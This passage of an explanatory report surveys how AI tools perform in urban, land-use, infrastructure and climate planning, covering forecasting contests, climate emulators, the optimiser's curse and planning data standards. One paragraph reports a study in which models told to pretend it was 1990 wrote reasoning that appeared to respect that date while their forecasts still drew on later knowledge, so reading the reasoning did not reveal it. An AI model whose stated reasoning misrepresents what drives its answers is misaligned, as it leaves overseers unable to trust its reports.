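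The models' written answers are better evidence of weakness. Some models invented regulations by mixing rules from different places or periods. When a zoning request involved a conflict between neighbourhood character and affordable housing, models typically listed the considerations and advised balancing everyone's interests, but a planning committee needs a recommendation it can accept or reject.

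Of the 25 models, 22 were small ones that anyone can download and three were cheaper commercial models. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged about 84%. Today's strongest models would probably score higher, but the differences between countries may persist. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91% on the American questions and 47% on the Chinese ones, so a planning office should test a model on its own country's rules before relying on it.

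### Recommending land uses that store carbon

Project Resilience, a non-profit project hosted by the UN's telecommunications agency, works on a much larger scale. *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (Young, Francon and colleagues, 2023) describes its land-use program, which divides the world into a grid and recommends how to change land use in each square so that the land releases less carbon or absorbs more. The program consists of two neural networks, which learn by adjusting many numbers until their outputs improve.

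One network, the predictor, emulates BLUE, a slow simulation that calculates how much carbon plants and soil gain or lose when, for example, a field becomes forest. The researchers trained it on BLUE's results for land-use changes since 1850.

The other network, the prescriptor, takes in a square's location, area and present land use, and recommends new shares for forest, crops, pasture and other land. Nobody knows the ideal shares, so the researchers could not train it on correct answers and evolved it instead. They began with 100 versions, used the predictor to score each one on a sample of land, and made new versions by combining good ones and adding small random changes. They repeated this for 100 generations. The prescriptor cannot recommend clearing land that people have never disturbed, such as primary rainforest, or changing the size of cities.

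#### The trade-off curve

The search aims to lower emissions while changing as little land as possible, and these aims conflict. Turning most farmland into forest would absorb a great deal of carbon but change an enormous amount of land, while leaving all land as it is would absorb no extra carbon. Between these extremes, the search keeps every policy that no other policy beats on both aims. These policies form a curve on a graph, and a government can choose a point on it according to how much land it is willing to change.

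Young and colleagues compared the evolved policies with two simple rules for turning land into forest. An even rule takes the same proportion of every type of land. A ranked rule starts with the type whose conversion saves the most carbon. No human planner took part. The average results for policies that change about a fifth of the land are:

| Policy | Land changed | Carbon absorbed per hectare |
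|---|---|---|
| Even rule | 19.8% | 12 tonnes |
| Ranked rule | 19.8% | 14 tonnes |
| Evolved policy | 19.7% | 18 tonnes |

The evolved policy absorbed nearly 30% more carbon on average than the ranked rule for the same amount of change, but it did better on both aims in only one of 24,204 test cases. Its average was higher because it made very large changes in the places where they had the most effect and almost none elsewhere. The ranked rule could not do this because the researchers capped its changes at 35% of the land in any one place. A rule that started with the places where each hectare saved the most carbon would be a harder baseline to beat, and might achieve much of the same gain. The simple rules also did slightly better than the evolved policy when only a little land changed, and Young and colleagues describe small changes as the most realistic.

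The evolved policies change more land in areas such as the US Midwest, the Gulf of Guinea and South Asia, mostly by turning cropland into forest, so those areas bear more of the burden. Adding a third aim, to lose less cropland, led the search to some policies that beat the ranked rule on all three aims by converting more pasture instead. People who make their living from grazing animals might not consider those policies an improvement.

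#### Predicting and causing

A planner needs to know what a change in land use would cause, and past data can be misleading. Suppose farmers abandon only their worst fields, and trees grow back there slowly. A model trained on those fields would underestimate how much carbon new trees would store on good soil. BLUE avoids this problem by calculating the effect of each change from assumptions about how much carbon different plants and soils hold. The predictor's estimates of these effects are therefore only as good as those assumptions, which leave out fires, droughts and the effects of a warmer climate on plants.

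The predictor can also make mistakes. Its average error on land-use changes from 2012 to 2021 was just 0.05 tonnes of carbon per hectare, but most past changes were small, while the prescriptor often recommends large ones. Another type of model was slightly more accurate on the same test, but the researchers rejected it because its estimates for large changes were far too low. The predictor they chose predicts the effects of large changes better, but it wrongly predicts that some deserts would release a lot of carbon if they became cropland. Running the final recommendations through BLUE would be a stronger check.

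A recommendation can also have effects outside the square it applies to. If wheat fields in one country become forest, the price of wheat may rise, and farmers in another country may clear trees to plant more wheat. The program scores each square separately, so it would count the new forest as a gain even if an equal area of forest were cleared elsewhere.

A UT Austin press release, *With Evolutionary AI, Scientists Find Hidden Keys for Better Land Use*, describes the results as "optimal environmental policy solutions". Young and colleagues more cautiously call the program a proof of concept. It divides land into squares about 28 kilometres across at the equator, treats all crops as the same, and measures cost by the area of land changed, not in money. A ministry might use it to decide which regions to study, but it is too coarse to plan land use in a particular valley.

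### Early warnings on Hong Kong's public works

Hong Kong's Project Surveillance System, which is in regular use, checks whether projects under construction are spending money at a normal rate, but it doesn't choose which projects to build. The government introduced it in October 2018, using 20 years of records from finished projects, according to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's page *Recent Consultancy Projects*. The method resembles reference class forecasting, but is applied during construction instead of before it.

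*Artificial Intelligence*, an Association for Project Management article apparently written by one of the system's developers, explains the flags. A project gets a red flag if its spending is in the lowest or highest 5% for comparable projects, a green flag if it is in the middle 40%, and an amber flag otherwise. Department heads review the amber projects, and the senior official in charge of public works discusses the red ones at regular meetings. For example, one project was due to take three and a half years but had spent only 1% of its money after the first year. Its team expected to catch up, but the red flag prompted senior officials to ask how it would.

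This part of the system needs only simple statistics. The developers later added a neural network that forecasts a project's final cost from its progress, its planned length and the share of its budget already spent.

According to the article, red flags for overspending were right 69% of the time, compared with 3% for flags assigned at random. This suggests that the spending records contain a useful signal, but random flags are a very weak baseline. Many project managers already use earned value management, which compares the cost and value of completed work with the plan. Ian Heptinstall, a reader, asked in a comment on the article how the new system compares with that method. That comparison would be much more useful to a government deciding whether to buy such a system.

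The neural network's forecasts had an error of 8% for the whole portfolio of projects, where individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose 100 projects of equal size each have a typical error of 40%, and the errors are independent. The typical error in the total is then 40% divided by the square root of 100, or 4%. A finance ministry could use that total to plan next year's budget, even though the manager of a single hospital could not rely on the forecast for that hospital.

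APM also credits the tools with savings of nearly €1.5 billion a year across more than 500 projects. It isn't clear how much of this comes from cheaper construction. The average project in Hong Kong was already costing 15% less than forecast, and only 10% of projects needed extra money. Departments were setting aside more than they needed, and better forecasts let them release some of the excess for other projects. That is a real benefit, but a government whose projects usually overrun would have much less to release. Lin reports in the South China Morning Post that, according to a senior official, Hong Kong has saved about HK$190 billion on more than 540 public works over nine years. We can't tell from this total how much of the saving came from the warnings and how much from better contracts, simpler designs or lower prices.

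The warnings are also hard to judge when they work, because if officials rescue a project after a warning, the overrun never happens and the warning looks like a false alarm. The government could instead compare projects just inside the red zone with those just outside it. A project in the top 4% for spending is very similar to one in the top 6%, but only the first goes to the senior meeting. If projects just inside the red zone usually finish closer to budget, the meetings are probably helping.

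#### Electricity grids

Planning a grid involves many choices that affect one another, so it should suit this kind of software. But the national plan for Britain's electricity system, described earlier, relies on a least-cost model that its operator does not call AI. The case studies in *AI-in-the-Loop Planning for Transportation Electrification* (2025) use AI to help planners in Austin, Texas, assess sites for electric transport. These sites affect how much power a district needs, but choosing them is a much smaller task than deciding where to put power lines and power stations. Neither example tests AI as a grid planner. The British operator could do so by giving a learning program the same data as its own model and comparing the cost and reliability of the two plans.

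Planners' everyday uses of AI also fall well short of choosing projects. *5 Ways Planners Use AI in Their Work Today*, from the American Planning Association's Planning Magazine, describes tools that predict train delays, check building permits, catch drivers parked in bus lanes, spot wildfires and study which streets older people like to walk along. A planner could use some of these results when deciding what to build, but none of the tools proposes a layout or picks a project.

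### What the scores leave out

Critics can object that these programs outscore human designers only because researchers give them goals that are easy to measure, such as walking distance, and leave out who owns the land, its history and whether residents agree. The Beijing study supports this objection, because the researchers kept Huilongguan's roads, homes and parks but treated all the other land as empty. A program could therefore raise its score by putting a clinic where a market now stands, without counting the cost of demolishing the market or compensating the traders. The human designers worked under the same assumption, so they could not use any experience they had of dealing with landowners and residents.

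Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real plans must deal with land ownership, public rights of way, segregation and gentrification, and that most of their experiments ignored hundreds of practical rules. They say planners can add such rules to the program. They tested one, which forbids putting a school next to a hospital, by removing the forbidden sites from the program's list of choices and training it further. The service score stayed at 0.64 and the ecology score rose from 0.71 to 0.75, though the extra training may explain the rise. The test shows that a program can follow a clear rule with little or no loss in either score. Hundreds of rules at once would leave far fewer sites to choose from and might lower the scores.

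*Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI* (Yang, Li and Biljecki, 2025) argues that a program trained on past decisions will tend to repeat old injustices, such as giving poor districts fewer services. It proposes language-model agents that explain their reasoning, formally check every plan against the rules, and revise it after planners have rated it and commented on it. The paper presents a design and reports no trial of it. It also lists turning ambiguous planning rules into a form that software can check as a difficult, unsolved problem.

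The reply is more convincing for ownership than for consent. A planner can mark private plots on the map and exclude them, or give each one a price. The price may be wrong, since an owner can ask for more once the plan is public, but planners without AI have the same problem. Some local history, such as a list of protected buildings, is also easy to enter, but it is harder to enter the fact that residents distrust the council because it cleared their parents' street.

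Nobody can enter residents' consent into a planning tool in advance, because consent depends on people having had a real say. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes an attempt to simulate consent, in which language models played residents with different daily needs and discussed how to divide up the land. Planners could use such a discussion to find likely objections before they publish a draft. But the real residents would not have agreed to anything, and they might object to something the simulated ones never mentioned.

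### Do planners and AI do better together?

A planner who can edit the program's output might benefit from its search while accounting for what the search leaves out. Zheng and colleagues propose that a designer sketch the main centres and axes of the neighbourhood, the program fill in the facilities, and the designer then adjust the result.

The researchers gave the same sketches to the program and to five professional designers. In Dahongmen, the program's best plan beat all the designers' plans, by 12.3% on service and 5% on ecology. In Huilongguan, it did 14.3% better on ecology and about as well on service. After two days of training, the program took less than a second, while a designer took 50 to 100 minutes.

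One hundred designers with postgraduate training then compared ten pairs of plans without knowing which came from the program. In Huilongguan, a majority preferred the program's plan in all five pairs, by as much as 85 votes to 15. In Dahongmen, the program's plans received between 43% and 57% of the votes. So the program had not raised its scores by sacrificing qualities that professionals notice. But the designers saw only drawings, and none of them had to live or run a shop in the neighbourhoods.

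This experiment compared plans made by a program and by designers from the same human sketch. It did not test whether designers produce better plans with the program's help. The time saving is also uncertain, because it leaves out the hours people would spend on the sketch, corrections and any consultation.

*Generative AI for Urban Design* (2025) describes a program that gives designers more control by letting them review and change the work at each stage. It draws the roads and land uses first, then the buildings, then the details. The program beat other image-generating methods on visual quality, variety and how closely it followed the designer's guidance. These measures don't show whether the neighbourhood would work better once built.

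The clearest evidence that human input helps comes from Project Resilience. The researchers gave the search two simple policies to start from, one that changed nothing and one that turned as much land as possible into forest. Without them, the search found no good policies for small changes in ten attempts, and overall it barely matched the ranked rule. Adding nineteen more human-designed policies made no significant difference. The search needed a little human knowledge, but that knowledge came from researchers setting up the program, not from planners correcting its recommendations.

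A trial of joint planning would ask two groups of planners to plan the same real district, with its owners, budget and existing buildings. One group would have the program, and the other would have only its usual software. Residents and landowners would need to be among the judges, because they know things about the district that aren't on the map.

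## How far ahead can forecasts and climate models be trusted?

The programs that plan sea walls and neighbourhoods all depend on predictions of what each plan would do. Forecasters improve when they soon find out how wrong they were. Someone who predicts that a hurricane will reach Florida in three days can check the forecast then and adjust the method before the next storm. An engineer who estimates in 2026 how often a flood barrier will close in 2080 will probably never find out whether the estimate was right. Machine learning needs this feedback even more than people do, because a program learns by comparing thousands of predictions with results.

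### AI's record on short-range forecasts

Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from nearly 5,000 past storms and almost 20 terabytes of data on the global atmosphere. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible futures for each storm, including rare ones in which the storm suddenly strengthens.

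The 2026 season tested the model on new storms. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, gives results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's errors in forecasting a storm's path five days ahead were up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center. It forecast storm strength as accurately as the centre did, but a method that blends several models and corrects their biases was the most accurate. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model correctly forecast that Hurricane Isaias would reach the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana. Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of the year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so most of the season's evidence probably comes from the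 Pacific.

The centre has used DeepMind's model in its official forecasts since 2025, so the 30% gap is between the model alone and experts who could see its output but still did worse. Lowry explains that this is partly because the centre deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, since officials cannot order an evacuation and cancel it six hours later. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, the model had smaller errors than the centre, but its early forecasts jumped around far more. Infrastructure planners face a similar choice between accuracy and steadiness, because they can't move a substation every time a demand forecast changes.

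A model that forecasts one quantity well may forecast another badly. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted the paths of storms well but predicted their strength less accurately than a simple historical average. Its developers found the fault by checking forecasts against real storms, and their correction cut the error by about two-thirds in tests on the 2025 season. Nobody can yet check an AI model's forecasts for 2080 against measurements, so a similar fault in them could go unnoticed.

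AI systems have also nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about politics, business and economics. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 did about 12 points worse than the professionals.

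A second contest, ForecastBench, has produced similar results. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It has a commercial interest in doing so, but it fairly points out that Metaculus questions are all short-term.

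Some of the contest questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price gives a rough probability. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A program could do well by copying the price, but no such price exists for the demand on a particular power line in 2060. Even on short-range questions, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) finds that language models' accuracy varies widely with the subject and the wording.

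### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Very few people have made long-range forecasts precise enough to score today. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, notes that old forecasts are often too vague to mark right or wrong, and that governments may have stopped measuring what was forecast. One exception began in 1988, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked again and added questions about which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last deadline had passed in 2022.

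Their follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how well the forecasters distinguished countries that would change from those that would not. For example, given one country that went nuclear and one that didn't, the score is the chance that a forecaster had given the higher probability to the one that did. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is the same as guessing.

| Forecast | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
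|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, all forecasters | 0.86 | 0.75 |

These scores are much better than guessing, even after 25 years. The specialists on nuclear weapons also beat a formula that was given the actual rate at which countries later went nuclear, at both 10 and 25 years. Specialists on borders did no better than other forecasters. The researchers say the results differ because a country needs certain technology, money and political motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for too many different reasons. By this reasoning, planners can expect better long-range forecasts of how a concrete wall will wear than of where people will want to live.

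The evidence is thin, though. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including 4 specialists on nuclear weapons, and 34 in 1997, including 11 specialists. Three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) acquired nuclear weapons. The specialists had given Iran a 52% chance on average, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that if Iran had built a bomb and its neighbours had followed, the specialists' advantage would have disappeared. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

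The study also looked at how people underestimate the speed at which small risks add up over long periods. If the chance of a flood is 1% a year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Software calculates this correctly, which is a small advantage, but someone still has to supply the 1%, and that figure will change as the climate changes.

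### Long-range tests of AI

No AI system has a 25-year forecasting record, because the systems are too new. Researchers can instead run a backtest, in which a program forecasts past events without access to their outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a language model can be tested this way on events that happened after its training data end, provided that it cannot look up the answers online. But a new model's training data end recently, so the test covers months rather than decades.

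Backtesting a planning tool by telling a current model to pretend it is 1990 could produce an impressive result that is almost no evidence of how well the tool forecasts. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tried this kind of instruction with nine models, as part of a test on 477 forecasting questions. The models' reasoning seemed to respect the pretended date, but their forecasts still benefited from information about what happened later, so reading the reasoning was not enough to detect the problem.

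A more honest method is to train a model only on old texts. One such model, talkie, was trained on books, newspapers and other documents published before 1931. Its makers then measured how unexpected short descriptions of later events were, given that training. According to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, this measure rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The model's output describes a second world war as unlikely and portrays 2026 with steamships and railways (The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* has more examples).

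This is the closest yet to a long-range test of AI, but it measures surprise, not forecast accuracy. Talkie is also far smaller than today's best models and was trained on much less text, so a stronger model might have done better. Some later facts also slipped into its training data, such as Franklin Roosevelt becoming president in 1933, as Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model and a test of 2,344 historical events, partly to check that the model contains no information from after its cutoff.

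### Climate models and their emulators

Climate models have a better long-range record than political forecasters, at least for global temperature. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched it, rising to 14 when the researchers corrected for modellers' wrong guesses about greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. The physics was mostly right decades ahead, and several of the misses came from failing to foresee emissions. However, a town planning its drains needs to know about local rainfall, which is much harder to project than average global temperature.

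To train a fast emulator of a climate model, researchers run the full model on a few possible paths for future emissions. The emulator receives the yearly amounts of carbon dioxide, methane and air pollution on each path, and learns to reproduce the full model's maps of temperature and rainfall. The researchers keep one path out of training and compare the emulator's maps for that path with the full model's.

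*ClimateBench v1.0* (Watson-Parris, Rao and colleagues, 2022) provides a standard test for climate model emulators. It tests them on a scenario with middling emissions, after training them on data that include both higher and lower emissions. The test therefore shows how well an emulator fills a gap between examples, but gives little evidence of how it would perform outside their range. It also compares the emulator with a climate model instead of the real climate, so it can't reveal errors that the two share.

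#### A simple method that beats deep learning

Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) ran a simple method called pattern scaling on the same test in *The Impact of Internal Variability on Benchmarking Deep Learning Climate Emulators*. For each place on the map, the method fits a straight line relating local climate to global warming. If a town has warmed by 1.5°C for each degree of global warming in the full model, pattern scaling predicts that it will keep warming at that rate. The method beat a deep-learning emulator with 100 million adjustable numbers on three of the four climate measures in the test.

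The researchers traced part of this result to natural swings in the weather, such as El Niño years. ClimateBench averages only a few runs of the full model, so some of these swings remain in the data used to score the emulators and make the comparison less reliable. When the researchers used the average of 50 runs, deep learning was more accurate on rainfall, but pattern scaling was still more accurate on temperature. A city that wants projections of summer heat can therefore start with pattern scaling and ask anyone selling a more complicated emulator to show that it is more accurate.

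#### Conditions outside the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest hurricanes (categories 3 to 5) from an AI weather model's training data, then tested it on category 5 storms. Its everyday forecasts were as good as before, but it could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could forecast some of the strongest storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

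Although this test was of weather forecasting, the result also matters for climate emulators. Some future conditions will be new in one place but already familiar in another. London's summers may come to resemble those of present-day Bordeaux, for example, and a model trained on global data has examples from Bordeaux. But no region has modern measurements of a large ice sheet collapsing for a model to learn from. Ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem either, because the model trained without strong storms scored just as well until it had to forecast one.

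### Models that join the climate to the economy

Ministers also want to know whether a policy is worth its cost. Integrated assessment models are used to estimate this by linking economic activity to the emissions it produces, the warming those emissions cause, and the damage that warming does to economic output. A user can add a policy such as a carbon tax and compare its cost with the damage it avoids. DICE, a well-known model by the economist William Nordhaus, does this with a fairly small set of equations.

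The damage formula is the least reliable part. In the 2016 version of DICE, yearly damage is about 0.236% of world output multiplied by the square of the warming in degrees Celsius. The table compares this with an invented formula that uses the cube of the warming and gives the same damage at 2°C.

| Warming | Damage if it grows with the square | Damage if it grows with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4°C (roughly today) | 0.5% | 0.3% |
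| 2°C | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 6°C | 8.5% | 25.5% |

At today's warming, the two formulas' damage estimates differ by less than 0.2% of world output, far less than output varies from year to year for other reasons. At 6°C, one estimate is three times the other. Economists can't tell from present data which formula is more accurate, and a machine-learning program that fitted a curve to the same data would have the same problem.

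In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called models that estimate the economic damage from climate change "close to useless" for analysing policy. He argued that their damage formulas had no basis in theory or data, and that they could not estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which matters most in deciding how much a government should spend to avoid one. He also objected that some inputs, including the discount rate, were arbitrary. He worried most that the models make guesses look like knowledge. He later proposed asking experts how likely extreme outcomes are. Experts may not estimate this well either, because they have no past climate catastrophes of this kind to learn from.

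Defenders of the models, such as John Weyant of Stanford University, value them mainly for the comparisons they allow. A minister who thinks a carbon tax is too high and an adviser who thinks it is too low may be assuming different levels of climate damage, economic growth or solar panel prices. If both use the same model, they can change one assumption at a time to find out which one causes the disagreement.

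This defence works better for some questions than others. If the government has already decided to reach net zero by 2050 and wants the cheapest way to get there, the damage formula hardly matters, because every option leads to much the same warming. But the formula almost entirely determines the answer when the government is deciding how much warming to accept. Pindyck's criticism is therefore strongest when a planning tool is used to name the best policy overall, which is where it might look most useful to a finance ministry.

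Researchers have tried reinforcement learning on very simple models of the climate and economy. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) used one that describes the world with three numbers: the carbon in the air, the size of the economy, and people's knowledge of renewable energy. Without intervention, the simulated world kept burning fossil fuels and passed a climate limit. The learning program could slow economic growth, support renewable energy, or do both. By trial and error, it found sequences of these actions that kept the world within the limit without letting the economy become too small.

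Wolf, Nardelli and colleagues (2023) reached similar results in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* They call the implications modest because the simulated world is so simple. They argue that the method is useful because analysts usually test a few policies they have thought of, while a learning program can find others. That seems right, but none of these experiments compares the program's policies with those of a real finance ministry, and the program cannot detect an error in a damage formula. It may even select policies that look good because of the error.

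### The optimiser's curse

Searching through more plans can make a tool's estimate for the chosen plan less accurate, even when its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose ten flood schemes would each bring £100 million of net benefit, and a model estimates each benefit with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £20 million. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But the planner picks the scheme with the highest estimate, which is the one whose benefit the model overestimated most.

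| Schemes compared | Average estimate for the best-looking one | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £131 million | £100 million |
| 100 | £150 million | £100 million |
| 1,000 | £165 million | £100 million |

The planner who compares 1,000 schemes overestimates the benefits by £65 million, even with an unbiased model and no deliberate manipulation. This matters a great deal for AI planning tools because their main selling point is that they can search so many plans. The flood programs in New York and Copenhagen considered far more than 1,000. They averaged each plan's results over many simulated futures, which reduces random errors but not mistakes in the simulator.

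#### How to correct the estimates

In real life some schemes are better than others, so a high estimate is partly luck and partly merit. Planners can allow for this by moving every estimate back towards the average. Let the real benefits have a mean of £100 million and a standard deviation of £10 million, while the errors have a standard deviation of £20 million as before. The correction is:

corrected estimate = 100 + *w* × (estimate − 100), where *w* = 10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 0.2

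The model's errors vary more than the schemes do, so only a fifth of an unusually high estimate is likely to be real.

| Schemes compared | Best estimate, on average | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £134 million | £107 million |
| 1,000 | £172 million | £114 million |

The wider search is still useful because it finds a scheme about £8 million better, although the gain appears to be £38 million before the correction. If the extra searching and checking cost £20 million, a government relying on the uncorrected figures would wrongly decide to pay for it.

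The correction can also change which scheme ranks first. A familiar kind of sea wall has an estimate of £130 million with a typical error of £10 million, so *w* is 0.5 and the corrected figure is £115 million. A novel floating barrier has an estimate of £150 million with a typical error of £30 million, so *w* is 0.1 and the corrected figure is only £105 million. The barrier ranked higher before the correction mainly because its estimate was less reliable.

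To do this sum, a planner needs to know how much schemes and errors usually vary. For roads, the records behind reference class forecasting can supply these figures, because they show how far past estimates were from the results. There is hardly any record for a storm surge barrier in 2080, so the planner has to choose *w* by judgement. Even a rough correction is better than none, because using the estimate uncorrected means assuming that the model makes no errors.

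Another remedy is to re-estimate the winning plan's value with a different model. If the new model's errors are unrelated to the first model's, the lucky errors that helped the plan win will not carry over, and the scheme that first looked worth £172 million will come out at about £114 million on average. Only the finalists need this check, so planners can search with a fast emulator and then test the finalists with the slow simulation. Running the same emulator again does not help, and a second model helps less if it shares the first one's data or damage formula.

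### Cheap forecasts and scenarios

A forecast can be useful without being perfect, especially if a minister would otherwise rely on intuition. *Design sketches* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes this case for two tools that current AI could already provide in a basic form. The first would let anyone ask a question about the future as easily as they search the web. It would make the question precise, look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent evidence and reply with a probability. Forethought thinks it would help even if it were less accurate than a superforecaster, because most people now rely on intuition or pundits.

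A council deciding where to put a substation, for instance, could ask an AI tool how likely it is that the district's electricity demand will rise by a third before 2032. It could get forecasts for twenty districts for less than a consultant would charge for one. Residents could use the tool too, and challenge the council if its own forecast seemed too optimistic. By 2032 everyone could check the forecasts against actual demand, and developers could use the results to improve the tool.

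The second tool would explore scenarios. A user would describe a situation and a possible policy, and the program would run hundreds of written simulations, with AI playing governments, companies or voters. Another AI system would decide the consequences of their choices. The program would then report the most common outcomes and the points where a small change made a large difference. This could suggest a danger that planners had missed, such as a private landowner going bankrupt halfway through a flood scheme.

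Forethought admits that scenarios are much harder to check than short forecasts. Nobody can find out whether a scenario about 2030 was informative until 2030. A mistake in the referee's judgement would also spoil every simulation that depends on it, so a hundred runs that agree might reflect one repeated mistake. The problem is far worse for 2080, because people will have to act on the scenario half a century before anyone can score it. Forethought also notes that language models are least reliable on questions where past cases help least, and that these are often the most important ones.

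Many planners already use AI without waiting for better evidence. OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight*, produced with the World Economic Forum, surveyed 167 people who study possible futures for governments, companies and other bodies. Most use AI, for example to spot early signs of change or help write scenarios. Many say it saves them time, but they also worry about its reliability and bias. The survey records what practitioners do and think, so it cannot show whether AI has improved their scenarios.

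### Checks that don't take fifty years

Backtests can partly replace the missing feedback. Researchers could give a planning tool only the data available in 1990, ask it to plan the power networks of fifty cities until 2020, and compare its choices with what the cities turned out to need. The tool must have no knowledge of later events, which rules out today's language models but not a forecasting system trained only on the old records. Fifty cities would also provide fewer than fifty independent tests, because the same recessions and fuel prices affected all of them. The researchers also know how history turned out. If they try twenty versions of a tool and publish the one that did best on 1990 to 2020, the optimiser's curse applies again.

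Backtests work best for things that change slowly and for stable reasons, such as pipe corrosion. They are weak evidence about the effects of a climate warmer than any on record. A bad tool would probably fail a backtest on 1990 to 2020, so passing is some evidence that a tool plans well, but its plans could still go badly wrong by 2080.

Engineers can instead use stress tests to find the conditions that would make a plan fail. They could simulate the learned rule for Manhattan's sea wall with the sea rising twice as fast as in any of its training futures, then with builders who always finish ten years late, then with both. They don't need to know how likely these conditions are. If the wall copes with a rise of up to 2 centimetres a year but fails at 3, the city knows to monitor the rate of sea-level rise. But people have to think of each stress first, and the simulator has to be able to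 represent it. If a flood model leaves out groundwater, tests of the wall won't show water coming up through the basements behind it.

Checking forecasts for consistency takes even less work. If a system gives a 30% chance that a barrier will fail by 2050 and a 20% chance that it will fail by 2080, at least one answer is wrong, because a barrier that fails by 2050 has also failed by 2080. Officials could run thousands of these checks in an afternoon. The checks would catch forecasts that contradict each other, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

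A planning authority can also test the tool on predictions that can be checked soon. Along with a plan for 2080, it could publish the same model's predictions for 2030 and 2035 of the local sea level, the number of barrier closures and the cost of repairs. If all three are wrong, the authority has good reason to reopen the plan while much of the money is still unspent. Accurate predictions would justify somewhat more trust in the model, but they would not rule out large errors at higher temperatures. The two damage formulas give almost the same answer today and very different ones at 6°C, so a model using the wrong formula could pass every check until the 2040s.

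## Is the data good enough?

A planning authority can check a model's predictions for 2030 only if somebody measures the sea level, the barrier closures and the repair costs. Many governments haven't collected such records, or keep them in incompatible formats that software can't use. Two other common problems are that records show what officials decided but not the results, and that models built on planning data contradict each other. Faster computers help with only some of these problems.

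### Data in incompatible formats

English councils receive more than 500,000 planning applications a year. Their files contain much of the information needed to count how many were for homes on land that floods, but it would be hard to extract because applicants enter the same details in different ways and each council stores them differently. Data on the councils' decisions exists in "dozens of different formats", according to MHCLG's *Building a data model for planning decisions* (2026).

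On 18 November 2026, MHCLG began consulting on England's first mandatory data standard for planning applications. MHCLG says the proposed regulations would require online application services to supply the information in one structured format that computers can read. Councils would process and publish it in the same format, and a national platform would combine it. The first version covers only the most common types of application, and the details may change because the consultation runs until 30 December. A standard for local plans has applied since 7 May 2026, but it covers only their timetables and housing requirements, according to MHCLG's *Chief Planner Newsletter* (2026).

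American agencies have similar trouble with environmental reviews. In April 2025 the US Department of Energy and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory held a workshop for environmental professionals on AI in permitting. *Workshop Summary Report on Using AI Tools to Improve the Efficiency* (Nally, Parker and colleagues, 2025) lists inconsistent or missing data standards and separate agency databases among the main barriers.

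Local rules are even more scattered. James McWalter, who runs the energy-siting software company Paces, told the workshop that the country has about 28,000 local jurisdictions, each with its own restrictions. Some define their units differently, and it can be hard to tell whether a rule permits or forbids something. Paces collects rules from websites automatically, but people still do about half the work of keeping its database current.

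Better standards can fix this problem in new records, and software can fix much of it in old ones, as Extract does for scanned maps. But a program that can read a document may not be able to determine whether the document still applies. When an audience member asked how the laboratory's tools would handle superseded drafts, or reviews written under rules that had since changed, Sameera Horawalavithana, who presented the tools, called this a major challenge. A better format also cannot supply information that an applicant never gave, such as how high the ground floor would be above the river.

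### Missing records where the risk is high

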